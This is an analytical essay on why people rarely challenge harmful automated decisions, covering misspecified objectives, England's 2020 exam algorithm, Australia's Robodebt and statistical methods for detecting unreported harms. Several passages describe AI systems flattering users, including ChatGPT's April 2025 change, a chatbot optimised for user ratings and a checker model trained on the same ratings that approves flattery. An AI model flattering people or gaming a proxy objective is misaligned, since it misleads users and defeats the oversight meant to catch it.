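All these definitions measure a decision against Y, and the decision-maker chooses Y. The paper calls the decision-maker's principles "ethical" only because the decision-maker is committed to them, whether or not they are morally justified. It notes that people can also dispute the principles, for example by arguing that a school shouldn't punish students for using AI, but it deliberately leaves such disputes aside. This is reasonable if the aim is for appeals to succeed, since a bank will more readily admit that it misapplied its own rule than that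 the rule is bad. But appeals based on these definitions can't correct a misspecified objective.

A hospital might use spending as a proxy for illness, like the one with the health-risk algorithm. Its target, Y, is 1 if a patient will cost more than $30,000 next year. A seriously ill woman will cost only $8,000 because she can't get to most of her appointments. If the hospital refuses her extra care, the refusal is normatively correct. Her file is accurate, and any good model would give the same result. A letter from her doctor confirming that she can't travel could even weaken her case, because it would lower her expected spending further.

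She could win if the reviewer applied a standard from outside the system, such as a law requiring the hospital to choose patients by medical need. The test therefore requires a standard the reviewer accepts, which need not be the operator's own.

### Objectives that fail the test

At least six kinds of misspecified objective tend to draw no individual challenges. The table gives the condition most clearly missing in each. Every example except the chatbot is invented.

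| Class | Missing condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target, applied consistently | A standard the reviewer accepts | Hiring software that predicts how long people will stay |
| Costs to people outside the decision | A decision about them | Navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street |
| Equally poor service for everyone | A comparator | Benefits adviser that keeps conversations short |
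| Target that stops before the harm appears | A traceable cause | Tutoring software that maximises this week's correct answers |
| Target that rewards shaping the user's judgement | A loss the person recognises | Chatbot trained on users' ratings |
| Rare disaster that hasn't happened yet | Any loss so far | Reservoir software that maximises electricity sales |

The employer in the first row has records of when people left but none of how well they worked, so it uses length of service as a proxy for quality. A candidate who would do excellent work for three years loses to one who would do mediocre work for ten. If the rejected candidate asks for a review, the employer will check her CV, conclude again that she would probably have left after three years, and confirm the rejection. It can also truthfully tell her that it applied the same rule to everyone.

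Residents of the quiet street notice the traffic and may well guess the cause. But the app made its decisions about the drivers, who all got home a few minutes sooner. Residents can complain to the company or the council, but they have no decision about themselves to appeal. In 2018 the borough of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about sixty streets to outside drivers at rush hour because navigation apps were sending them there. This took a public authority, and it restricted who could use the roads without changing the apps' objective.

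An AI benefits adviser that aims for short conversations might skip the long questions that establish who can claim a heating allowance, so none of its users hear about the allowance. A woman who asks her neighbours finds that they got the same advice, so she has no reason to think hers was bad. Comparing groups wouldn't reveal the problem either, because every group does equally badly and the system would pass the four-fifths rule.

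Tutoring software might learn to give generous hints, because hints produce correct answers. Two years later, some of its pupils can't do algebra. By then the pupils have a new teacher, and their parents are more likely to blame the teacher or the child than an app they have forgotten. The company can't see the problem either if it stops collecting data at the end of the week.

A chatbot that flatters its users could tell them about every decision it made and still draw no complaint.

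Finally, suppose a company's software keeps a reservoir almost full in order to sell as much electricity as possible. In a storm of a kind that comes once in 200 years on average, it would have to release a flood onto the town below. The chance of getting through twenty years without such a storm is

0.995²⁰ = 90%

If the software kept the water lower, so that only a once-in-1,000-years storm would flood the town, the chance of 20 years without a flood would be 0.999²⁰, or 98%. That outcome is therefore almost as likely under the dangerous policy as under the safer one, and the dangerous policy may also give the town cheaper electricity during those years. A flood would produce thousands of challenges that meet all five conditions, but they would come too late to prevent it.

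These classes overlap because many objectives lack several conditions. The ill woman at the hospital lacks both a comparator and an accepted standard, so changing the law would help her only if she also found out how ill the chosen patients were. Events can also supply a missing condition by accident, as when ChatGPT's sudden change in April 2025 gave users a comparator.

### Errors in a person's favour

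Even when a system draws many challenges, almost all come from people it treated too harshly. Suppose an exam board marks 1,000 papers, 100 of them 5 points too low and 100 of them 5 points too high. Some of the students marked too low appeal, and the board corrects 60 papers. No one appeals a mark that is too high.

| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Marks too low | 100 | 40 |
| Marks too high | 100 | 100 |
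| All wrong marks | 200 | 140 |
| Average error | 0 | +0.3 points |

The average error after the appeals is (100 × 5 − 40 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.3. Fewer mistakes remain, but the board is now slightly too generous on average.

If the marks only tell students how well they did, the appeals are a clear improvement. But if universities use the marks to fill a limited number of places, the appeals can leave a correctly marked student worse off. Before the appeals, she had 100 rivals with marks that were too high and 100 with marks that were too low. Now she still has the 100 overmarked rivals, but only 40 undermarked ones. She can't fairly object to the 60 corrections, because those students deserved them. Her grievance is with the 100 high marks, but she doesn't know who has them, and if she appeals, the board will find that her own mark is right.

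One-sided challenges can also mislead an operator that tries to learn from them. The exam board sees 60 confirmed errors, all too harsh, and could conclude that its markers are too strict in general. If it then raised everyone's marks, it would make the existing bias worse. A lender that learns from its repayment records has the opposite problem, because those records show its bad loans but not its mistaken refusals.

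### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to choose applicants. In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the exam regulator, Ofqual, explains how it replaced them. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got, and ranked the students in each subject. The teachers were optimistic, and accepting their grades would have raised the share of A*s, the highest grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year.

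Ofqual instead used a model to predict how many of each grade a school would have got in each subject. The model used the school's past results, adjusted for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams. The exam boards then handed out those grades in the teachers' rank order. If the model allowed a class of 20 two grades of A or above, the student in third place got a B, however good she was. Ofqual later studied how to identify unusual students for whom this method was unreliable.

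Students received their results on 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the process had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.2%. Of about 275,000 students, 177,000 had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

These students could see nearly everything they needed for a challenge. They had their grade in writing and knew that an algorithm had helped produce it. Many stood to lose a university place. From results day, they could also ask their school for the teacher's grade, an unusually good comparison because it was another judgement of the same student.

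They lacked a standard that a reviewer would accept. Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) said that only schools could appeal, and that they could do so if an exam board had used the wrong data or if the school's past results were a poor guide to that year's, for instance because it had unusually able students. *A-Levels 2020* (2020), by the higher education think tank HEPI, had criticised an earlier, narrower version of these grounds as far too limited. A school still couldn't appeal simply because it disagreed with the model, according to guidance on the website of Caroline Ansell, then an MP. The process thus resembled the one Freiesleben and colleagues describe, in which people can dispute how a system reached its answer but not its aim.

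Ofqual's student guide explained that the rank order was protected from appeals because moving one student up would push others down, and they would then need a chance to appeal too. This is a fair point, but the rule left students with no way to question their place in a ranking that largely determined their grades.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that the UK's exam regulators had mostly checked results in aggregate. They reviewed few individual grades before results day and expected appeals to deal with any problems.

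Students and their families protested publicly, and the press reported cases where the calculated grade was far below the teacher's. This pressure overturned an objective that students could not challenge through a formal appeal. On 17 August, four days after the results, the authorities gave every student the higher of the two grades. For GCSEs, the exams for 16-year-olds, the most common ground for a formal appeal that summer was that the school had supplied incorrect data, with 2,060 appeals, according to Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level*.

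The solution also kept every error in a student's favour. The share of A-level grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. In July, Ofqual had warned in *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) that using the teachers' grades unchanged would be unfair, because some schools had been much more optimistic than others and students from both would compete for the same places. A student with strict teachers now competed with students whose teachers were generous, but her grade was exactly what her teachers had recommended, so she had little basis for a complaint.

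### What the exam students could not see

Many people believed that the algorithm had made things worse for poorer students, and the Office for Statistics Regulation considers this belief a key cause of the public's anger. But the regulators' analyses showed that the gaps between groups had not widened, which suggests that the protesters were wrong about what had changed. The analyses used the gaps of earlier years as their baseline, so they don't show that those gaps were fair.

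Students in small classes had a different advantage. No model can reliably predict the grades of three or four students from a school's past results. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' grades when a school had five or fewer entrants in a subject, and mixed them with the model's grades for groups of six to 15. Since teachers were optimistic, these students got higher grades.

On results day, the research group FFT Education Datalab (2020) worked out which schools benefited from the calculated grades. About one in ten A-level entries at fee-charging independent schools came from groups of five or fewer students, a higher share than at other kinds of school. The share of entries graded A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for students over 16.

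A student in a class of 25 could see that the A her teacher gave her had become a B, but not that a student at another school had kept an A because only four people there took the subject. The student who kept the A had no reason to complain, and an appeal by the one who got a B would have dealt only with her own school. Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* reports that Ofqual's technical report mentioned independent schools only in relation to a detail of the model, so outside analysts had to connect the published figures.

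FFT Education Datalab's working hypothesis was that small classes explained most of the independent schools' gain. Ofqual's later figures suggest that the full exemption explains only part of it. Exempt groups made up 8.3% of entries at independent schools and 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. Without those entries, the independent schools' share of grades at A or above would drop from 48.7% to 47.7%, so the exemption accounts for roughly one point of their 5.4-point gain. Groups of up to 15, where teachers' grades still carried some weight, may account for more.

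The comparison also depends on whether we measure the gain in percentage points or relative to the starting share. Comprehensive schools, which are state schools that don't select by ability, gained only 2.7 points. But they started at 19.5%, so their share grew by about 14%, compared with 12% for independent schools. The contrast with sixth-form colleges is large on either measure. Small classes therefore seem to have given some students an unfair advantage, but it is less clear that this mainly favoured private education.

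### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people do notice a harm and win their challenges. From 2015, the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. Payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period. The system divided this total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's real income (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*).

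Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earns nothing while on benefits. The system averages her yearly income of $13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $500 for each, including the 13 when she had no work. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, it would calculate that she was overpaid by $200 each fortnight on benefits. She would get a demand for $2,600, plus a 10% "recovery fee".

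Average income was a proxy for actual income, and a bad one for anyone with irregular work. The scheme still passed the five-condition test easily. People received a demand with the agency's name on it, often for a large sum, and could compare the figures with their payslips if they had kept them. They also had a standard that an outside reviewer would accept, because the law required the government to use their actual fortnightly income. The government's own lawyers had advised this in December 2014, before the scheme began.

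Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal that reviewed these debts made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging and about 114 accepting it. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. That is about 700 people for each tribunal decision, so the number of challenges was small. Some people may have settled their cases earlier or had other grounds for review. Others couldn't respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

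A single challenge exposed the fault. In March 2017, six months after the online system launched, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. His reasoning applied to anyone whose debt rested on averaging alone. But the tribunal heard such cases in private and didn't publish its decisions at this level. The department didn't appeal or tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. It cancelled a debt when it lost a challenge, but kept averaging other people's income.

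Kyrou quotes internal advice from May 2018 not to appeal one adverse decision, because doing so would put the method "squarely into the public arena". According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that not appealing had shielded the department from bad publicity.

Some officials didn't read the rulings. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had never read Carney's decision, and that 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (about 33 per person).

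The scheme collapsed after one recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in the Federal Court and the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, a broader group than the 381,000 people who had money taken from them. By June 2026 the scheme had cost the government over $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

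The English students succeeded in four days, while the Australians needed more than three years after the online launch. One likely reason is that all the students got their grades on the same morning and could see immediately that thousands of others had the same problem. Robodebt's letters went out one by one to people who often had little money or influence, and each successful appeal stayed private.

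### How many challenges are enough

If a rule is wrong in every case, a reviewer who examines one case properly can find the fault, as Carney did. Other faults look like ordinary mistakes until someone sees the same one several times. Suppose 10% of the challenges an operator receives come from the same fault, and a reviewer starts to suspect it after seeing it three times.

| How staff read the challenges | Chance that a reviewer sees the fault at least three times |
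|---|---|
| One person reads 20 | 32% |
| One person reads 50 | 89% |
| Ten people read 5 each | 8% |

One person reading fifty challenges would probably see a pattern that ten people would almost always miss if they each settled five and never compared notes. An operator with few challenges can therefore gain more by reading them together than by making it easier to complain.

Some faults wouldn't show up even if someone read every complaint. Complaints about the 2020 grades would have revealed thousands of students whose grades the model had lowered, but not the advantage it gave to students in small classes. Those students didn't complain, and finding the advantage required comparing their grades with other students' grades.

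Australia has since tried to make sure that someone notices problems that recur across cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues. A new tribunal opened in October 2024, and the law that created it requires its president to inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems found in its cases. The tribunal must also publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing.

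Kyrou, the judge who led the old tribunal when he gave his assessment, is confident that these rules together would prevent another Robodebt. He thinks the tribunal would have acted by March 2017 if the rules had been in force. That is plausible for a fault that already appears in the tribunal's cases. But he concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling by settling. The government did something similar in 2019, when it reduced another recipient's debt to zero after she took it to court.

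## Finding harms that no one reports

Australia's new tribunal can report a systemic problem only after someone brings it a case. If the people a system harms never bring one, someone else has to look for the harm.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of what an agency does. In a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups a way to complain and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms was sensible, because the people affected do most of the searching. They were responding to critics who thought Congress neglected its duties by patrolling so little.

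Individual challenges work as fire alarms. Whether they cost less than patrols depends on how many people notice the harm. In the earlier example, a system makes decisions about a million people and wrongs 10,000 of them. Suppose a review costs $50 and always shows whether a decision was right. The table uses the same rates of blaming and claiming as before.

| Method | Reviews | Errors found | Cost per error |
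|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms, half of those harmed notice | 398 | 200 | $100 |
| Alarms, one in 1,000 notices | 198 | 0.4 | $25,000 |
| Patrol, decisions chosen at random | 398 | 4 | $5,000 |

Checking decisions at random costs the operator less than waiting for complaints when fewer than about one in 200 harmed people notice the harm. Above that rate, waiting for complaints costs less.

A patrol also estimates how common errors are. About 300 random reviews, costing $15,000, would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. Complaints can't provide that estimate because nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

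*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a related dispute about delegation. Some scholars thought handing power to expert officials meant giving up control, because the officials would use their expertise to mislead legislators. Others assumed oversight would prevent this. That assumption is risky for AI systems if oversight consists only of alarms.

The arithmetic above assumes that a reviewer can recognise an error by looking at one case. That is true of a wrong figure in a credit file, but when the problem is a disparity or a bad proxy, every decision can look correct on its own. A patrol has to compare cases to find these problems.

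### Comparing outcomes by group

The simplest comparison needs a record of each decision, each person's group, and any details that might justify treating people differently. Conditional demographic disparity, the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend to courts, uses all three. Let D be a group's share of the people the system rejected and A its share of the people it accepted. There is demographic disparity if D is larger than A. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute R, such as a qualification:

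D_R > A_R

Wachter and colleagues use a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley as an example. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The table covers six departments.

| Department | Women among those admitted | Women among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 4% |
| C | 63% | 66% |
| D | 49% | 47% |
| E | 64% | 68% |
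| F | 52% | 47% |
| All six together | 32% | 46% |
| Average, weighted by applicants | 42% | 40% |

The university's apparent discrimination against women in the combined figures mostly disappears within departments, and in department A the difference clearly favours women. Women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. The weighted average in the last row accounts for this and shows a slight advantage for women.

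The result shows how large a gap is but not whether it is unlawful. Wachter and colleagues leave it to courts to decide how large a gap is acceptable and which attributes (R) are a fair basis for comparison. The choice of R can determine the result. If R is the proxy itself, the method hides the harm it is meant to find. With the health-risk algorithm, comparing patients with the same predicted spending would show Black and White patients qualifying equally often, while comparing patients with the same number of chronic conditions would reveal the disparity.

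The choice of test matters too. According to Wachter and colleagues, European courts have often asked whether a protected group makes up most of the people a rule disadvantages. This test works for women, who are about half the population, but poorly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a rule disadvantages 10 people from each group. Black employees are only half of those disadvantaged, so the rule passes, even though it disadvantages every Black employee and only one white employee in ten.

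### Changing one attribute

An investigator who can run a system doesn't need anyone's records. She can use a paired test, as Gao and colleagues did with hiring models, and count only the pairs in which changing one attribute changed the answer. If the system favoured the first version in n₁ pairs and the second in n₂, the test statistic is

z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

A z value above about 2 is hard to attribute to chance. Suppose hiring software sees 2,000 pairs and invites only the man in 90 of them and only the woman in 50. Then z is 40/√140, or 3.4, and the investigator has good evidence of bias. For GPT-5.4-mini, which preferred the Black name in 904 pairs and the White name in 871, z is only 0.8.

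Paired tests avoid the argument about R because each pair differs only in the chosen attribute. They can also reveal hidden decisions, since the investigator sees both answers while a real applicant sees at most one.

The method can miss discrimination because a system can pick up group membership from details the investigator leaves unchanged. Replacing a woman's name with a man's doesn't remove a career break or the name of a girls' school. A system with the wrong objective can also treat both versions identically and still do harm. The health-risk algorithm had no race input, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score.

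### Keeping some people off the system

An operator can also choose at random who is subject to a system, and later compare the two groups. This works only if the operator cooperates and can measure the outcome for everyone in both groups.

Suppose a new routing program raises the share of couriers who crash in a year from 2% to 3%. If the company assigned about 3,800 couriers to the new program and as many to the old one, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after a year at the usual 5% significance level.

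A lender can do something similar with the freelancers its model refuses. It picks 100 of the 500 at random and lends to them. If 90% would repay, about 90 do. If the model's estimate of 70% were correct, that many would repay less than once in 100,000 tries. The lender learns that its model is wrong. It loses money on about ten defaults, but interest from the other 90 loans may cover part of the loss.

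Such experiments measure an average effect, so they don't show how many people a change made worse off. They also fail when a system affects people who don't use it. A driver without a navigation app still sits in the traffic that the app redirects, and the residents of the quiet street are in neither group. The result also depends on which outcome the experiment measures. If the courier company compares only deliveries per hour, the new program looks better.

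Randomisation is easiest to defend ethically when nobody knows which system is better. An operator with good reason to think a program is dangerous shouldn't assign anyone to it, and if a program is beneficial, people in the comparison group miss out.

### Checking a different outcome

To find out whether an objective is wrong, someone has to measure what the system was meant to achieve, separately from what it was built to predict or maximise. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by comparing patients' risk scores with their diagnoses and blood tests.

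The benefits adviser that keeps its conversations short would need a similar check. The operator could choose 300 users at random and have caseworkers ask them the questions the adviser skipped. If 60 qualified for the heating allowance and the adviser had told none of them, the operator would have found the fault. The makers of the tutoring software could test pupils' algebra two years later.

A monitor that uses the system's own proxy can't do this. Let H be a patient's real need for care, C the amount she will cost, and S the system's prediction. Then

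H − S = (H − C) + (C − S)

Suppose the ill woman from the earlier example needs $20,000 of care next year, but the system correctly predicts that only $8,000 will be spent on her. The first term is then $12,000 and the second is zero. A monitor that compares predictions with spending measures only the second term, so it reports no error. Adding more patients or improving the monitor would make that measurement more precise but still leave out the $12,000.

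This applies to AI reviewers as well. If a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings and then trains a second model on the same ratings to check the chatbot, the second model will tend to approve flattering answers.

An independent measure can share some of the proxy's flaws. Doctors can't diagnose patients who never reach the clinic, so medical records may also make those patients look healthier than they are. If that happened more often to Black patients, Obermeyer and colleagues would have underestimated the gap.

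The measure may not stay independent either. Once the tutoring company trains its software to raise scores on the algebra test, the software may prepare pupils for that test without improving their algebra.

Above all, someone has to think of the right outcome to check. A caseworker who has never heard of the heating allowance won't ask about it.

### Pooling reports of bad outcomes

Some methods combine individual reports with active monitoring. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Dai, Gradu and colleagues propose a database where people report bad outcomes, and a statistical test that checks whether any group is overrepresented in the reports. People can report without knowing how anyone else fared.

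Let μ⁰ be a group's share of everyone eligible to report, such as all loan applicants, and μ its share of the reports. For each group, the test asks whether

μ > β × μ⁰

where the database's administrator chooses β. If β is 1.75, a group that makes up 10% of applicants has to send more than 17.5% of the reports.

A group may send many reports because it suffers more harm, or because its members report more readily. These two causes multiply:

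μ / μ⁰ = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk here compares the group's rate of harm with the average for the whole population. Relative reporting compares its number of reports per harm with the average. If the left side is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

Suppose no group's reporting exceeds the average by more than 25%, so that b is 1.25. A group that passes the test at β = 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than average.

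With stronger assumptions, the administrator can also estimate how common the harm is. Suppose a group's unharmed members report as often as the average person in the population, and its harmed members report twice as often. If the group sends 1.5 times its proportional share of reports, half its members must have been harmed.

### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and the administrator wants to know about a problem early. But if she ran an ordinary significance test after every report, she would eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which remain valid however often she checks the reports.

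One of these tests works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and bets that the next report will come from it. After each report, she multiplies the money by

1 + λ(x − βμ⁰)

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The full method adjusts λ as it goes along, but fixing it at 1 shows the principle. If the group makes up 10% of the population and β is 1.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85.

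If the group sends exactly 15% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. The money doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 10%. But if the group sends 30% of the reports, the money typically reaches $290 after about 80 reports in total.

### Vaccines and mortgages

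Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order they had arrived and compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, after 34 to 111 reports. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed in May or early June, after 241 to 612 reports. US regulators had authorised the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds only in May.

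The tests might therefore have identified the groups at risk with less data than researchers used at the time. But the administrator would have needed to suspect myocarditis first, and published case studies had raised that suspicion. The database also includes reports that manufacturers and health professionals must file, so it didn't rely on patients recognising the problem.

The mortgage experiment studies something closer to an automated decision. An investigation by the news organisation The Markup found racial disparities in 2019 US mortgage approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used data on 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reporting system existed, so they simulated three versions of one. In the first, people with healthy finances were the most likely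 to report a refusal. In the second, everyone who was refused a loan reported it. In the third, people with poor finances were the most likely to report.

The table gives the results of the betting test for 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The ranges cover the three versions, each averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports.

| β | Reports before the first alarm | True relative risk of the group flagged |
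|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 403–638 | 1.65–1.70 |
| 1.4 | 718–1,542 | 1.68–1.77 |
| 1.6 | 1,688–4,157 | 1.71–1.82 |
| 1.8 | 4,629–16,425 | 1.76–1.98 |

The test found groups that actually fared worse, even when many of the reports came from people with poor finances. Raising β made the test need far more reports, but the harms it found were only slightly more severe, so Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β. A faster test with weaker guarantees was less reliable. In one setting, it flagged a group after an average of 271 reports, but the flagged groups had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

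The method's weak point is that nobody can calculate b from the reports alone. In the simulations, the researchers knew its true value, and the group that reported most readily did so at 1.4, 2.3 or 2.7 times the average rate, depending on the version. If b is 2.7, an alarm at β = 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm. The flagged groups were in fact at higher risk, but an administrator without the full data could not have known this.

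The simulated applicants were also very willing to report. If one applicant in 1,000 sent a report, the 183,000 applicants would produce 183 reports, less than half the smallest number in the table.

### Noticing the outcome without the unfairness

To use such a database, people need to notice that something bad happened, but they don't need to know it was unfair. A woman with healthy finances can report that a bank refused her loan even if she thinks the bank was probably right. The method can find some disparities that no individual could perceive, such as the one affecting the group B applicants who received rejection letters.

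The method can't find a harm that nobody notices. A woman who never saw the job advert has no bad outcome to report, and the man with the flattering chatbot thinks his outcome was good. The method can also miss a harmed group whose members are less likely to report. If they suffer twice the average harm but send half as many reports per harm, their share of the reports equals their share of the population (2 × 0.5 = 1), and the test never flags them. Felstiner and colleagues argue that class and education affect who complains, so this is a realistic worry.

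Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, extend the idea from group disparities to AI failures in general. They propose that each reporting system should cover one AI system, interpret reports together, and specify what the administrator will do if a pattern appears. They know of no such public system in mainstream use. Complaints on social media helped with ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, but they point out that the flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts. Complaints about a dull fault that affects only a few people will not spread as widely.

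Posts that aren't complaints can be informative too. The paper cites an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support became much more common after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Someone monitoring the forum could have seen this increase almost as it happened, though posts alone can't show how common such use was or what caused the increase.

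### Which method finds which harm

No single method covers all five kinds of unperceived harm.

| Why people don't notice | Methods that can help | What can remain undetected |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is hidden | Paired tests; comparing groups in the operator's records | Decisions that nobody records, in systems outsiders can't run |
| The pattern shows only across many cases | Comparing groups; pooled reports | Disparities between groups that nobody thinks to compare |
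| They never see the better alternative | Paired tests; exceptions made at random | Which individuals lost, and what they would have had |
| The harm is too small or too late | Large randomised groups with long follow-up | Changes that affect a whole society at once |
| It feels like a benefit | Checking an independent outcome | Harms that depend on a disputed view of what is good for someone |

None of these methods would find the reservoir software's once-in-200-years flood risk. They all compare outcomes, and in most years there would be no bad outcome to compare. To find the risk, an engineer would have to think of the storm that could cause the flood and then simulate it.

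### Missing data and too many groups

An analyst can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. The vaccine reports contained no information on race, so Dai and colleagues could only test for differences by age and sex. Analysts can estimate race from names and addresses, as Coots and colleagues did for personal loans, but the method adds errors and doesn't work for characteristics such as disability.

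The US government may soon collect less of this information. Since 1966, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work, has required larger employers to report their workforce demographics each year. On 21 July 2026, its commissioners voted two to one to propose ending the requirement, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Opponents, including former Democratic commissioners, said the agency would lose a critical tool for uncovering patterns of discrimination.

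These reports are an imprecise tool for auditing AI because they count the people a company employs, not those its software rejected. But the EEOC has used them to decide where to investigate. Without them, it would start fewer investigations on its own and have to depend more on the 88,000 or so complaints it receives each year.

Even with complete data, there may be too many groups to check. Suppose an operator records ten attributes with three possible values each. The operator can define a group by choosing one of the three values for each attribute or leaving it open, so there are 4¹⁰ groups, or about a million. Testing all of them at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 52,000 false alarms even if the system were perfectly fair.

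The operator can avoid this by demanding stronger evidence for each group. With the earlier acceptance rates of 10% and 6%, it would need about 3,600 applicants per group instead of 720. But dividing a million applicants among all combinations of the ten attributes leaves about 17 people in each. Wachter and colleagues advise testing a group on its own if there was good reason to suspect bias before anyone looked at the data, and otherwise relying on combined measures like the weighted average for Berkeley.

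Pooled reports are better suited to testing large numbers of groups. In the betting example, going from 29 groups to a million raises the number of reports needed from about 80 to about 230. This holds only for groups as large as the one in the example. If two groups have the same relative risk, the test flags the larger one first.

Cost is another obstacle, and it falls mostly on organizations that gain little from finding a fault. The lender has to pay for its random loans, and the benefits agency has to pay for its caseworkers' interviews. An operator that finds an unreported harm may also have to compensate people who would never have asked for compensation. Many operators will have little reason to look for such harms unless the law requires it.

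### The US retreat from disparate impact

Disparate-impact law gave American organisations one such reason, because a court or agency could hold them responsible for a gap they did not intend. The federal government has been withdrawing from this approach since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies not to enforce disparate-impact rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*.

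The largest changes came in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In the same week, the Transportation Department said it was rescinding part of its rules on disparate impact, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports. On 23 July the Education Department rescinded its own rule, and it will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (Ma, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*). In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases, for reasons given in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The health department has issued a final rule dropping the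 disparate impact standard. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines the rule's effects on racial disparities in health.

As of the autumn, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Supreme Court was also due to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect employment cases.

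Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court, because Congress wrote them into the employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The rules for schools, hospitals and transport rest instead on Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue under Title VI rules over unintended effects. Only the agencies could enforce those rules, so repealing them ends that enforcement without giving individuals a way to bring claims themselves.

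The administration's main argument is that liability for statistical gaps pushes organisations to discriminate on purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote that the guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making" (quoted in Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The Federal Trade Commission also argued that such cases exceed its legal authority.

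Civil rights groups condemned the Education Department's repeal. Schools have suspended and expelled Black students more often than others, and racial justice advocates have pushed for policies to reduce the gap. Defenders of the old standard can also point out that intent is hard to prove, and that a policy can exclude people even if no one meant it to.

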